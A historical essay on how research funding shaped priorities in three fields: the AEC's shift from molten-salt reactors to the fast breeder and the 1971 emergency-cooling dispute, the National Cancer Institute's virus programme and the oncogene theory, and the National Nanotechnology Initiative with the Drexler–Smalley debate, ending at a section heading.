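Oak Ridge's candidate dissolved its fuel in hot liquid salt. It was meant to breed fuel from thorium, a metal that turns into uranium-233 after absorbing a neutron. Breeding from thorium works with slow, or "thermal", neutrons, so engineers called the design a thermal breeder. A test reactor, the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, started up in June 1965, ran for six months without interruption and switched to uranium-233 fuel in 1968. It did not breed, and Oak Ridge wanted money for a larger one that would.

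The money for thermal breeders never came. Weinberg mentions in his memoir that the AEC set up an office labelled "Fast Breeder" but none for thermal breeders, according to extracts in *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg's autobiography* (2022) on Energy from Thorium, a website that promotes thorium reactors. The wording mattered a little here, because both reactors were breeders but only the fast breeder had a budget category.

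Milton Shaw had run the AEC's reactor development division since late 1964. He had been an aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose team built the Navy's first nuclear submarines with strict central control and exacting standards. Under Shaw the molten-salt programme shrank steadily. In December 1969 the molten-salt experiment ran out of money and shut down, and at Christmas the government cut Oak Ridge's thermal breeder budget by two-thirds. In January 1973 Shaw's division ordered the remaining work to end within three weeks.

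The laboratory's official history, in ORNL Review (1992), attributes the cuts to the AEC's determination to proceed with the fast breeder. Paul Haubenreich, who had supervised the experiment, gave the same explanation in an interview described in Energy from Thorium's *50th anniversary of MSRE shutdown* (2019). But the laboratory was losing funding for other reasons too. The Vietnam War squeezed science budgets, and inflation took up to a quarter of the value of Oak Ridge's funding between 1965 and 1970. Its staff fell from nearly 5,500 in 1968 to fewer than 3,800 in 1973. The breeder explains why molten salt did worse than most of the laboratory's work, but not all of the laboratory's losses.

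Rofer (2015) makes a broader but overstated accusation in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, that from about 1968 Shaw abandoned everything except the sodium-cooled breeder. The AEC suspended Oak Ridge's gas-cooled reactor in 1966, before the supposed turning point, because electricity companies had chosen water-cooled designs. It increased gas-cooled research again in 1972, when a manufacturer won four orders. Molten-salt research also resumed after the oil crisis of late 1973 and continued until 1976. Rofer, who was a young employee of the reactor division at Los Alamos when the AEC abruptly dissolved it, acknowledges that a full explanation would need research in the AEC's archives.

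The alternatives to the fast breeder survived as small research programmes because the AEC would not pay for the next large reactor, and without one a design has little chance of being proven. Some of Oak Ridge's engineers moved to the favoured fast breeder programme, where they tested fuel assemblies and metals. Others left reactor design. By 1972 about 75 scientists and technicians at the laboratory were preparing environmental impact statements.

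### Less money for the reactors people were building

Meanwhile, between 1965 and 1970, American electricity companies ordered about a hundred light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as the coolant. Manufacturers were soon designing plants of 1,000 megawatts, far larger than any they had run. Radioactive waste in a reactor's fuel continues to give off heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the fuel could melt. In a plant below about 400 megawatts, the containment building could hold the molten fuel, but by 1966 the AEC had realised that in larger plants it might not. The safety of larger plants therefore depended on emergency cooling systems, which spray or flood the core with water, and nobody had tried one in a real accident.

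The AEC planned to break a coolant pipe on a small working reactor in Idaho, in an experiment called the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT. It broke ground in 1964 and expected to run the test in 1968, but by early 1970 Shaw's division was predicting late 1974.

The budget for light-water safety research was falling at the same time, from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971, according to Walker. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in 1970. The Bureau of the Budget had refused the increases the AEC wanted, and asked why the agency needed more safety research if it was already licensing plants. Shaw's superiors and Congress insisted on progress with the breeder, so Shaw took money from light-water safety research.

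Adding the two lines for 1970 gives about $30 million, roughly what light-water safety alone had received a few years earlier. Much of the money cut from light-water safety had therefore moved to breeder safety. Safety's share of the total budget, later a point of dispute in nanotechnology, would not have shown this shift. The priorities were still strange, because the AEC was spending more on the hazards of a reactor that might be ready in the 1980s and less on those of plants about to open.

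Idaho researchers also suspected Shaw of diverting LOFT's money to the breeder, but Walker's account doesn't support this, since LOFT's allocations rose gradually. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly, and in 1967 the AEC changed LOFT's purpose from watching a core melt to testing whether emergency cooling would save it. Shaw also imposed strict quality standards on every component. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* puts more of the blame for LOFT's problems on these standards, which were so demanding that suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps. The shortage of money did more damage to the smaller experiments around LOFT. In early 1971, eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs.

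Shaw neglected some of this work partly because he believed that good engineering and reliable back-up systems would prevent meltdowns, and that studying them in detail was a waste of money. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's expert panel, wanted research on meltdowns and on designs that could survive them even if emergency cooling failed. Shaw's division ignored such requests. The breeder had made money scarce, but the two sides also disagreed about what safety required, and the division might have ignored the requests even with a much larger budget.

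### The emergency cooling dispute

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on Semiscale, a model reactor with an electrically heated core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break.

The model was crude. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and it had a single cooling loop where commercial plants had two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. The tests showed that engineers' methods for predicting how real systems would behave had left out something important, but not that those systems would fail. The researchers could not repeat the tests quickly, because they had dismantled the model to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it.

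Manufacturers' experiments had indicated that the zirconium tubes that hold the fuel would swell by no more than 60 per cent when overheated. Oak Ridge found that swelling might exceed 100 per cent, enough to obstruct the cooling water. The manufacturers also maintained that the tubes would not fail below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but in Oak Ridge's tests they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees or 35 minutes at 1,950. A brittle tube can shatter, and if the core collapses, water can no longer circulate through it.

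The AEC tried to keep these results to itself until the *Washington Post* reported the Semiscale tests on 26 May 1971, nine days before Nixon's message on the breeder. On 19 June, before its task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim criteria that limited the temperature the tubes could reach in an accident to 2,300 degrees. Walker argues that it acted so quickly mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were awaiting decisions, and White House officials worried that the dispute would harm the president's energy plan. Political support for the breeder had given the AEC another reason to settle a safety question before it had the evidence.

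Seaborg asked the budget office to restore money for light-water safety. The office offered $2 million, but a senior AEC official told Congress that the programme needed an extra $30 million or $40 million.

The interim criteria satisfied neither outside critics nor many of the AEC's own researchers. William Cottrell, who directed Oak Ridge's nuclear safety programme, warned the AEC that his staff doubted the temperature limit would prevent brittleness under all conditions. In January 1972 James Schlesinger, Seaborg's successor, opened public hearings, which lasted all year and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Lawyers cross-examined Cottrell and several colleagues, sometimes for days.

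Researchers across the AEC's laboratories disagreed about the criteria, but those at Oak Ridge generally thought the research behind them was inadequate. Weinberg, with Schlesinger's agreement, had urged his staff to speak without reservation. He complained to the physicist Hans Bethe that parts of the AEC had "refused to take it seriously until forced by intervenors", meaning the groups that opposed new plants. Relations were worse in Idaho, where researchers would meet a reporter from *Science* only in secret. The AEC tightened its criteria in 1973.

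By then Weinberg had lost his post. Oak Ridge's official history says he retired in 1972 and began a new career in energy policy. It also acknowledges that the laboratory's emphasis on safety had made him unpopular with some AEC staff, and that the hearings "no doubt influenced" the change of management. Nuclear Green (2011), a blog that favours molten-salt reactors, says he was fired after clashes with Shaw and Holifield over reactor safety and the molten-salt reactor. Holifield also objected to Oak Ridge seeking work outside nuclear energy, and he had Congress rebuke the laboratory for it in 1970, when two senators proposed turning it into a national environmental laboratory.

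The official historian has reason to be tactful about the dismissal, and the molten-salt advocate to make that reactor its main cause. The timing does not show which explanation is right, because the hearings and the final order to stop molten-salt work came within weeks of each other. Weinberg's candour about safety probably contributed to his removal, but there is no good evidence that it was the only cause. The removal did not end his influence, since he went to the White House in 1974 to head an energy research office.

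### Clinch River and the case against Shaw

In 1972 the AEC chose Oak Ridge as the site for its demonstration breeder, the Clinch River plant. Congress cancelled it in 1983, before it had produced any power. Costs had risen, and critics feared that a plutonium economy would help more countries build bombs. Uranium had also turned out to be plentiful and cheap, so the forecast that had made the breeder urgent was wrong, and the United States would not need one for at least another twenty years. Breeders were technically possible, since France, Russia and Japan did operate fast reactors.

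That mistake also weakens the case for the rejected molten-salt breeder, which was another answer to uranium scarcity and would also have been hurt by cheap uranium. Its supporters could still argue, as Weinberg did, that it was safer. In 2015 Oak Ridge National Laboratory held a workshop on a new generation of molten-salt reactors (*MSRE's 50th*, 2015). This renewed interest supports the view that the AEC had dropped a promising line of research, but it does not show that the research would have led to a competitive power plant. Even Rofer thinks the experiments of the 1960s were barely a proof of concept.

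Rofer's most serious charge is that continued safety research might have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, but this is hard to support. At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps worked, but operators misread the situation and turned them down. At Fukushima a tsunami knocked out the power supply. Neither accident began with the kind of large pipe break that dominated the 1971 dispute. The meltdown research that the advisory committee wanted would have been more relevant, though one can only guess what it would have changed. Walker adds that the questions about emergency cooling eventually proved resolvable. The better-supported complaint is that for several years the AEC licensed large reactors on less evidence than its own advisers thought necessary.

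Shaw's defenders could reply that light-water reactors were by then industry's responsibility. A hundred orders suggested that the technology was no longer experimental, and governments have good reason to stop subsidising a product that companies are selling. Manufacturers did test their own safety systems and shared the cost of some AEC projects. But they declined to take over the rest of the research, because they considered their designs safe enough already and thought the AEC should pay to answer its own questions. The zirconium results show the danger of relying on the manufacturers' tests alone.

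The AEC could leave the development of light-water reactors to industry, but it still had a legal duty to decide whether they were safe. Its licensing staff had no budget of their own for safety research and depended on Shaw's division, whose most important task was to build the breeder. In 1974 Congress broke up the AEC and gave its licensing work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later sponsored safety research itself, including Oak Ridge's long-running study of cracks in reactor vessels.

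## The War on Cancer and the search for cancer viruses, 1964 to 1989

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. Politicians and journalists came to call the effort it funded the "War on Cancer". The research most closely associated with that slogan, a search for viruses that cause human cancer, had been an organised programme since 1964. The slogan therefore didn't start the search, though it may have helped it grow.

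### Mary Lasker's campaign

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research for decades, was the person most responsible for the Act. Her main aim in the 1940s was national health insurance, and she turned to research funding after that failed, according to MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*. The historian Robin Scheffler, whose book *A Contagious Cause* (2019) covers the virus hunt, described her methods in an interview with the Cancer History Project. She first asked for a Manhattan Project against cancer. When that was refused, she learned to work through the annual budget, and in the 1950s she increased the funding of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, fivefold. By the late 1960s the Vietnam War was straining research budgets and her friends had left the White House, so she turned to public campaigning.

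Her leading medical ally was Sidney Farber, a Boston pathologist who had used a drug in the late 1940s to produce temporary remissions in children with leukaemia. Farber argued that doctors could make great progress against cancer before biologists fully understood it.

Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, describes how they got their law. In April 1970 Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas persuaded the Senate to set up a panel of consultants on "the conquest of cancer". Lasker largely chose its members. The financier Benno Schmidt chaired it, with Farber as co-chairman. When the panel reported in December, Yarborough complained that the government spent 89 cents per American on cancer research and $125 on the war in Indochina. The panel said that the past decade's discoveries had opened far more promising lines of research than ever before, and it wanted a new government agency to pursue them.

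The NIH and most biomedical scientists opposed the resulting legislation. According to Rettig, the public and its representatives were eager for results, while scientists were acutely aware that turning research into treatments is slow and uncertain. The Senate still passed its bill by 79 to 1 and the House by 350 to 5.

They won one concession, since the final Act left the NCI inside the NIH. But the institute could now send its budget request straight to the president, who also received an annual evaluation from a new President's Cancer Panel. The Act also gave the NCI more freedom to use contracts. Its budget also grew quickly. Yarborough had put federal spending on cancer research at $200 million in 1970. An obituary in The Cancer Letter, a cancer research newsletter, says the institute's budget rose from $400 million to more than $800 million under Frank Rauscher, its director from 1972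 to 1976. Spending therefore roughly quadrupled in six years, before adjusting for inflation.

### A vaccine for an undiscovered virus

The idea that a virus might cause cancer went back to Peyton Rous of the Rockefeller Institute in New York. In 1911 Rous ground up a chicken's tumour, passed it through filters fine enough to stop bacteria, and showed that the filtered liquid gave other chickens the same tumour. Few cancer researchers pursued the idea, because people do not catch cancer from one another. Interest revived after 1953, when other laboratories confirmed that Ludwik Gross had transmitted leukaemia between mice in a similar way. Researchers soon found more viruses that cause cancer in animals.

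The polio vaccine gave them another reason for optimism. It had arrived much sooner than most experts predicted, after a charity spent heavily on a single goal. It also left many skilled virologists looking for a new problem, and some moved to cancer viruses. They were redirected partly because they had finished their earlier work.

In 1964 the NCI launched a special programme to find a human leukaemia virus and develop a vaccine. It later extended the search to other cancers and renamed it the Special Virus Cancer Program. Prominent virologists and many doctors doubted that human cancer viruses existed. Scheffler looked for the discovery or scientific consensus that had justified the investment and could not find one. In the Cancer History Project interview, he compared the programme to a moonshot in which engineers had started building the rocket while people still disputed whether its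 destination existed.

Carl Baker, who planned much of the programme and directed the institute from 1969 to 1972, answered doubters at meetings by counting how many people had died of cancer in the past few minutes. With so many dying, he thought, the institute should prepare for every stage at once, from discovering a virus to mass-producing a vaccine. In *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute’s Viruses and Cancer Programs*, he defends the planning methods and points out how poor the basic materials were at first. Laboratories were working with mislabelled cell cultures, many of them contaminated with other viruses.

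The programme paid for research through contracts, in which the institute decides what work it wants and pays a laboratory to do it. Under an ordinary NIH grant, scientists propose their own project and a panel of outside scientists judges it. Contracts make sense for buying mice or purified virus, but the programme also used them for open-ended research.

Wade (1971), in *Special Virus Cancer Program*, an investigation for *Science*, reported that the programme's budget had grown from $10 million in 1964 to $36 million in fiscal 1971 and $49 million the year after. The last two sums are about 18 per cent of Yarborough's figure of $200 million for 1970 and 12 per cent of the institute's $400 million for 1972. These percentages are rough because the totals come from a speech and an obituary, but they suggest that the virus programme's share of the institute's money fell as the War on Cancer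 began, even though its budget grew.

Wade found that three officials each controlled at least $6 million, the total awarded by the NIH panel for virology grants. One of them, Robert Huebner, ran his own laboratory and used many of his contracts as extensions of it. Of the nine people on the committee that reviewed these contracts, six held contracts from the programme and two worked for the institute. Members often received the paperwork on the morning of the meeting. An abstention effectively counted as a vote in favour, and anyone voting against had to explain why in writing.

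In 1971 three groups of contractors announced probable human cancer viruses. Huebner's allies decided that the first was a mouse virus that had contaminated the culture, though later tests made this less certain. Their rivals dismissed the second, which had been grown in cats, as a cat virus.

Nearly all the critics Wade cited were anonymous because they feared losing funds. Many disliked contracts on principle and would have gained if the money had gone to grants. But some well-known virologists had recently taken contracts, partly because money from other sources was scarce. These virologists had fewer alternatives than Myers's medical researchers, who were so expensive to redirect because they had other options.

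### The Zinder report

In 1973 the institute's advisory board asked Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist at Rockefeller University, to lead a review. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarised the findings in March 1974. In fiscal 1972 the programme had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, while the institute's ordinary virology grants totalled $7 million for about 100 projects. The average contract was worth more than four times the average grant. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own work. Zinder's committee thought that the programme "seems to have become an end in itself", and that the almost automatic renewal of contracts had contributed to the poor quality of some of the research.

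The committee supported the institute's level of spending on viruses and considered a viral cause "probable" for some human cancers. But it wanted the institute to end all existing contracts over three years, let anyone compete for the money and put outside scientists in the majority on the review committees. The report is therefore good evidence that the contract system protected insiders, but it does not support the view that competent people in 1974 thought the virus hypothesis was a mistake.

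In its reply, reprinted by the Cancer History Project (1974), the institute said that the contracts supported 2,290 people, including 230 trainees, and had led to 1,183 publications in a year. It insisted that the programme supplemented ordinary grants rather than replacing them. It also agreed to set up new review committees on which outsiders would outnumber NIH staff at every meeting. The programme ended in 1978, although parts of it continued under other names.

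### From viruses to the cell's own genes

By then some virus researchers had found a different explanation for cancer. Rous's virus stores its genes as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered the enzyme that such viruses use to copy their RNA into DNA, which let laboratories make DNA copies of viral genes. Other researchers had traced the ability of Rous's virus to cause tumours to a single gene, *src*, by studying mutants that had lost this ability.

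In 1976 the group led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus at the University of California, San Francisco, asked where *src* had come from. They copied the virus's RNA into short radioactive strands of DNA and mixed these with RNA from a mutant that lacked *src*. Strands copied from the rest of the virus paired with the mutant's RNA, and the group removed them. The remaining strands matched only *src*, so the group could use them as a probe to look for the gene elsewhere. The probe matched DNA from healthy chickens and, less exactly, DNA from other birds.

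An inherited gene would produce this pattern, because it changes slowly as species diverge. The simplest explanation was that *src* had begun as a normal cellular gene that an ancestor of Rous's virus had picked up. Biologists now call the normal version of such a gene a proto-oncogene and the cancer-causing version an oncogene.

The finding meant that cancer could arise without a virus. If every cell already contains genes that can make it cancerous, a chemical or radiation might trigger them by damaging the DNA. Robert Weinberg and other molecular biologists soon found similar genes by transferring DNA from tumours with no viral origin into normal cells and looking for the pieces that made those cells cancerous. One theory now seemed to cover causes of cancer that separate groups of specialists had been studying. Bishop and Varmus received the Nobel Prize in 1989.

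The theory left some things unexplained. *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* describes an experiment in which David Dolberg and Mina Bissell injected Rous's virus into four-day-old chicken embryos. The virus spread widely and *src* was active, but no tumours formed. The infected cells did become cancerous when the researchers grew them outside the embryo. Something in the surrounding tissue had prevented this, and a research programme focused only on genes could easily miss it.

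In *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue that the virus programme led directly to the oncogene theory, which historians have often treated as a break with the programme. Huebner and his colleague George Todaro had proposed an early version of the theory in 1969, in which normal cells carry dormant cancer genes left behind by ancient viruses. They were wrong about where the genes came from, but they had already told virologists to look for cancer genes in healthy cells.

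### Fujimura's bandwagon

The oncogene theory spread very quickly in the early 1980s. The best-known explanation is in Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), which defines a scientific bandwagon as a situation in which large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach. Fujimura argues that this bandwagon grew quickly because the theory came in a standardised package with recombinant DNA methods, which are techniques for cutting, joining and copying genes. Laboratories could use the theory to choose which gene to study and to interpret the results, and the methods to carry out the experiments.

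The methods and materials for studying oncogenes had become easy to obtain. A widely used manual of gene-cloning recipes came out in 1982, and companies sold the necessary enzymes by mail order. One laboratory received so many requests for its oncogene probes that a technician spent all day preparing and posting them, until a non-profit collection took over. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA sequences, described giving the method to a student who had never tried it. The student worked out about 1,000 letters of DNA in seven months, and by 1986 machines were doing work that would once have earned a doctorate.

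A package like this makes it easier for scientists to change topics. One established researcher who studied how radiation damages cells added oncogenes to this work by sending a student to a nearby laboratory to learn the new techniques. Switching was even less risky for newcomers. A graduate student in immunology switched to an oncogene after a professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." AI interpretability research later acquired a comparable package.

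Fujimura drew on interviews with scientists, students, administrators and company managers, observation in university and industrial laboratories, and documents, all collected up to 1986. This evidence is very useful for explaining why individuals joined, but it does not show how many of them would have studied the same genes without the package. Nor does she compare the field with one that had a promising theory but no convenient methods. She says further research is needed to establish whether packages matter as much elsewhere. She also says little about the possibility that people joined because the theory was right. Drugs that block the products of particular oncogenes began to reach patients in the late 1990s, which suggests the early enthusiasts were at least partly right.

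Fujimura's funding figures also need care. The NIH recorded 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. But its database had no category for oncogenes before 1983, and scientists had good reason to use the word once it became fashionable, so some of the nineteenfold growth in funding must be relabelling. Fujimura also gives figures for a broader category, cancer projects that involved manipulating genes. Their funding grew twelvefold, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987, which is a more believable measure of real change.

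The word "oncogene" was also useful in Washington. Vincent DeVita, the institute's director in the 1980s, told Fujimura, "Molecular genetics is a term nobody in Congress understands. Oncogenes they know." He would point at a congressman and explain that they both had genes that could cause cancer. In 1984 the institute spent $198 million on molecular genetics, about a sixth of its $1.2 billion budget. That was close to the virus programme's share in 1971, and neither approach ever received most of the money.

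### What lost ground

Whether other research suffered depended largely on whether total funding was growing. In the early 1970s the institute could expand almost everything at once, so the clearest complaints came from outside cancer research. In June 1974 the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria said on television that the cancer programme was taking money from basic research. The Cancer Letter reported that members of the institute's advisory board partly agreed.

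By 1983 the institute expected no budget increases, and DeVita acknowledged that it would have to cut some work to fund research on oncogenes. Chemotherapy research had already been cut by about 30 per cent in six years. This is the best-documented loss, but it may have been sensible. DeVita said that the institute had dropped things it no longer needed to do. The chemotherapy programme had spent about $330 million between 1955 and 1971, much of it on testing chemicals more or less indiscriminately, and according to Wade it had missed many of the more useful drugs.

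The closest, though inexact, counterpart to reactor safety in cancer research is work on prevention and on environmental causes, such as industrial chemicals and tobacco smoke. The virus programme affected this work more than its share of the whole institute's budget implies. In fiscal 1971 it took nearly two-thirds of the money available to the division that studied the causes of cancer, which left roughly $20 million for every other cause. Lasker's panel itself blamed smoking for the rise in lung cancer, so competent people already knew that this work mattered. Other countries chose differently. MIT News reports that through the 1960s Germany looked more extensively at environmental causes, while Britain and France put relatively more emphasis on treatment.

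The War on Cancer did bring some new money for prevention. Cantor, in *Between Prevention and Therapy*, describes a programme on diet and cancer that began in 1974 amid "a flurry of new initiatives". Its head, Gio Batta Gori, had been a planner in the division that ran the virus programme. The diet programme was in crisis by 1977, and Gori left the next year. Politicians were also less keen on prevention than on cures. In November 1973 the institute's advisory board passed a resolution that named cigarettes as a prime factor in the increase in lung cancer and asked for publicity. Four months later the White House had not acted on it, and *The Cancer Letter* reported that it had been "lost or overlooked".

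Support for immunotherapy, which uses the immune system against tumours, was more mixed. According to the historian Toine Pieters, the biologist Mathilde Krim, an associate of Lasker's, got the panel's report to include interferon as a promising treatment. Interferon is a protein that the body makes in response to viruses. The campaign therefore helped at least one kind of immunotherapy. In the 1980s, however, Memorial Sloan-Kettering in New York, the country's largest cancer centre, moved from immunology to molecular biology and replaced its leaders accordingly. Immunotherapy returned in the 2010s as one of the main treatments for several cancers. It counts as a neglected direction, but the new drugs relied on discoveries about immune cells that nobody had made in 1980, so more money at that time might not have produced them much sooner.

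### Whether the hunt paid off

Scheffler accepts that the programme failed in its search for a single virus behind human cancer. It spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars over 15 years, more than the Human Genome Project cost. But he argues that it also built much of modern molecular biology. It supplied laboratories with viruses, cells and animals that they could not have bought, and it gave molecular biologists who had worked on bacteria a way into research on human disease. He thinks the link between tumour viruses and the genetics of cancer would otherwise have taken much longer to discover.

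Many of the people who agree had a stake in the answer. Baker was defending his own record. DeVita, who said that the knowledge gained from viruses justified the entire budget of the War on Cancer, was asking Congress for more money. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, called the programme's reputation as a failure "unfair", but he led a laboratory that specialised in tumour viruses.

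The best support for Scheffler comes from the programme's critics. Zinder's committee said that much of its testing and development work was absolutely necessary and could never have won ordinary grants. Wade, in a largely critical article, credited the programme with foresight for arranging to mass-produce viruses before there was much demand for them. After Temin and Baltimore's discovery, the programme could supply other laboratories with $4.5 million worth of virus to study the new enzyme. But it refused some materials to qualified outside scientists, which limited this benefit.

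The case for the research contracts is weaker. Neither Temin nor Baltimore had one when they discovered the enzyme, although the programme had given Baltimore some virus. One insider told Wade that grants could have funded the same work for between a sixth and a tenth of the cost. That is a guess, but nobody has shown that the contracts were good value. Abir-Am (2020), in *Robin W. Scheffler, A Contagious Cause*, is also unconvinced that the infrastructure redeems the programme. She points out that it did more for molecular biology than for medicine, and that the money might have gone to better treatments or to environmental causes of cancer. The evidence is much stronger for a programme that supplies shared materials than for one that also chooses the theory.

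The virus hypothesis turned out to be partly right. Seven viruses are now known to cause cancer in people. The first, Epstein–Barr virus, was discovered in 1964 in tumour cells from African children. In 1980 Robert Gallo's group at the NCI found another, which causes a rare leukaemia. In 1983 researchers in Germany identified two types of human papillomavirus in cervical cancers. *Oncogenes and RNA splicing of human tumor viruses* attributes 10.8 per cent of human cancers to viruses, and *Current In Vitro and In Vivo Models to Study MCPyV-Associated MCC* attributes at least 15 per cent.

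Vaccines against two of these viruses, papillomavirus and hepatitis B, now prevent many cancers, as the programme's founders had hoped. But the institute was slow to see the value of a hepatitis B vaccine. In 1978 its director asked a group of eminent scientists to assess the state of cancer research. Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, argued for a vaccine because infection seemed to lead to liver cancer. Baltimore objected that nobody understood how. Blumberg replied that doctors had often developed vaccines without knowing how a virus causes disease. As Scheffler tells it, Baltimore ended the argument by saying that even if a vaccine prevented every case of liver cancer in Africa, it would not meet their mandate to deal with cancer at home.

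## Nanotechnology, relabelled research and the safety budget, 2000 to 2016

In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which would nearly double federal spending on research at very small scales. One editorial suggested that few people had marketed basic research so well since Nixon announced the War on Cancer. McCray's history of how supporters sold the initiative to Congress, *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005), quotes the editorial but points out that the public could see why cancer research mattered, whereas the promoters of nanotechnology also had to supply a vision of the future. They took much of that vision from Eric Drexler, an engineer whose own kind of nanotechnology then received little or none of the money.

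### How the word changed its meaning

A Japanese engineer had used "nanotechnology" in 1974 for machining parts to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Drexler made the word famous in 1986 with a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, but used it for something much more ambitious. He imagined "assemblers", machines no bigger than a protein molecule, which would build products to an exact atomic plan. An assembler would position a reactive molecule so that it bonded only where intended. Drexler's 1981 paper had suggested that chemists could start by designing proteins that worked as simple machine parts. The resulting machines would then build a second, more capable generation.

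Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, already do something similar when they follow genetic instructions to link small molecules in the right order. If assemblers could also copy themselves, they could multiply until they were making goods cheaply on an enormous scale. The same idea led to the fear of "grey goo", in which unstoppable machines would consume whole ecosystems.

The government's definition came from a different group. Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), started a programme on very small particles in about 1991 with roughly $3 million. He wanted a much larger one that mainstream scientists would take seriously, and in March 1999 he proposed it to the White House at a cost of about $500 million a year. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review ordered by Congress, the initiative's definition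 required work to be at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), to use properties that arise from small size, and to involve control of matter at the atomic scale.

Singling out this range makes good scientific sense. Cutting a one-centimetre cube of material into ten-nanometre cubes leaves the volume unchanged but increases the total surface area a millionfold, from 6 square centimetres to 600 square metres. Atoms at a surface react more readily than atoms inside, so a harmless or inert substance may behave differently as a fine powder.

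But the range also covers a lot of older science. Small molecules are about a nanometre across and proteins several nanometres, so chemists and biologists had worked at this scale for generations. By 2006 ordinary microchip factories were making wires 90 nanometres wide. Much of the rest of this older science was the study of fine particles and long-chain molecules, including the colloid science that promoters in the 1910s had called the key to life.

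The definition did not exclude assemblers, which would have met all three conditions better than most of the research that agencies funded. Assemblers lost out on funding because the agencies paid for things that laboratories could already make and measure. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) also accuses the leaders of a "funding coalition" of deliberately trying to exclude his version of nanotechnology. He had a stake in the dispute, but some of those leaders did attack his version publicly.

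It is harder to say whether Congress was misled. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, argued that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, another name for Drexler's idea. Some speeches support this. In 1998 Neal Lane, who became one of the initiative's main advocates in the White House, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that would repair themselves. But members of Congress also had more ordinary motives. They worried about competition from Japan and Europe, semiconductor companies lobbied for the plan, and Senator Trent Lott hoped some of the research centres would go to states like Mississippi.

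Richard Jones, a British physicist, disputes the stronger claim that chemists hijacked a programme meant for Drexler, a story he describes in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* on his blog Soft Machines. The meaning of "nanotechnology" had begun to change before the government had a programme. By 1992 Drexler was saying "molecular nanotechnology" to distinguish his ideas from other people's, according to Nanotechnology Now's *nanotechnology history*, a promotional account. The fairest conclusion is that Roco's plan was open about what it would fund, but its supporters used Drexler's promises to make that research sound more revolutionary.

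### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. Smalley had also been one of the initiative's most persuasive witnesses in Congress. He argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible.

When two atoms bond, the atoms around them shift as well. Smalley reasoned that an assembler would have to control all of these atoms at once, with a separate "finger" for each. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre wide. They would also be sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off. Smalley concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a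 survey sympathetic to Drexler, replies that both objections concern building things by mechanical positioning, not self-replication. This is correct, since bacteria copy themselves without fingers.

Drexler replied in April 2003 with an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded. He said he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would bring one reactive molecule to the right spot, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes also position molecules without gripping every atom.

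The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work in water, and a tool that depends on water can't produce steel, copper or crystals of silicon. Drexler replied that he had mentioned biology only to show that machines could position molecules, and that his own designs would work without water and use different chemistry.

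The National Research Council describes several experiments that already bore on the question. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip is sharp enough to detect and move single atoms. In 2000 one group used the tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Another technique removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and in 2004 researchers in Australia used it to place single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. These results count against Smalley's claim that precise positioning would need many fingers, because one tip was enough. But the work was slow and extremely difficult, and none of it came close to a machine that could quickly build complicated solid objects.

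Jones thinks Drexler was right to look to biology but wrong to conclude that engineers should build tiny gears and factories. Water molecules constantly jostle anything this small, and the cell's machines are soft and make use of the jostling. This objection is a bigger problem for Drexler than the one about fingers, because it concerns designs that he and his followers did propose.

Smalley also had a political reason to dismiss assemblers. C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate* reports that he thought speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. In April 2000, a few weeks before a Senate hearing on the initiative's funding, the computer scientist Bill Joy published an article in *Wired* warning of self-replicating machines. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of them, followed in 2002. This doesn't make Smalley's chemistry wrong, but it helps explain why he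 insisted so strongly that assemblers were impossible, rather than making the more defensible claim that nobody knew how to build one.

### The experiments that the National Research Council recommended

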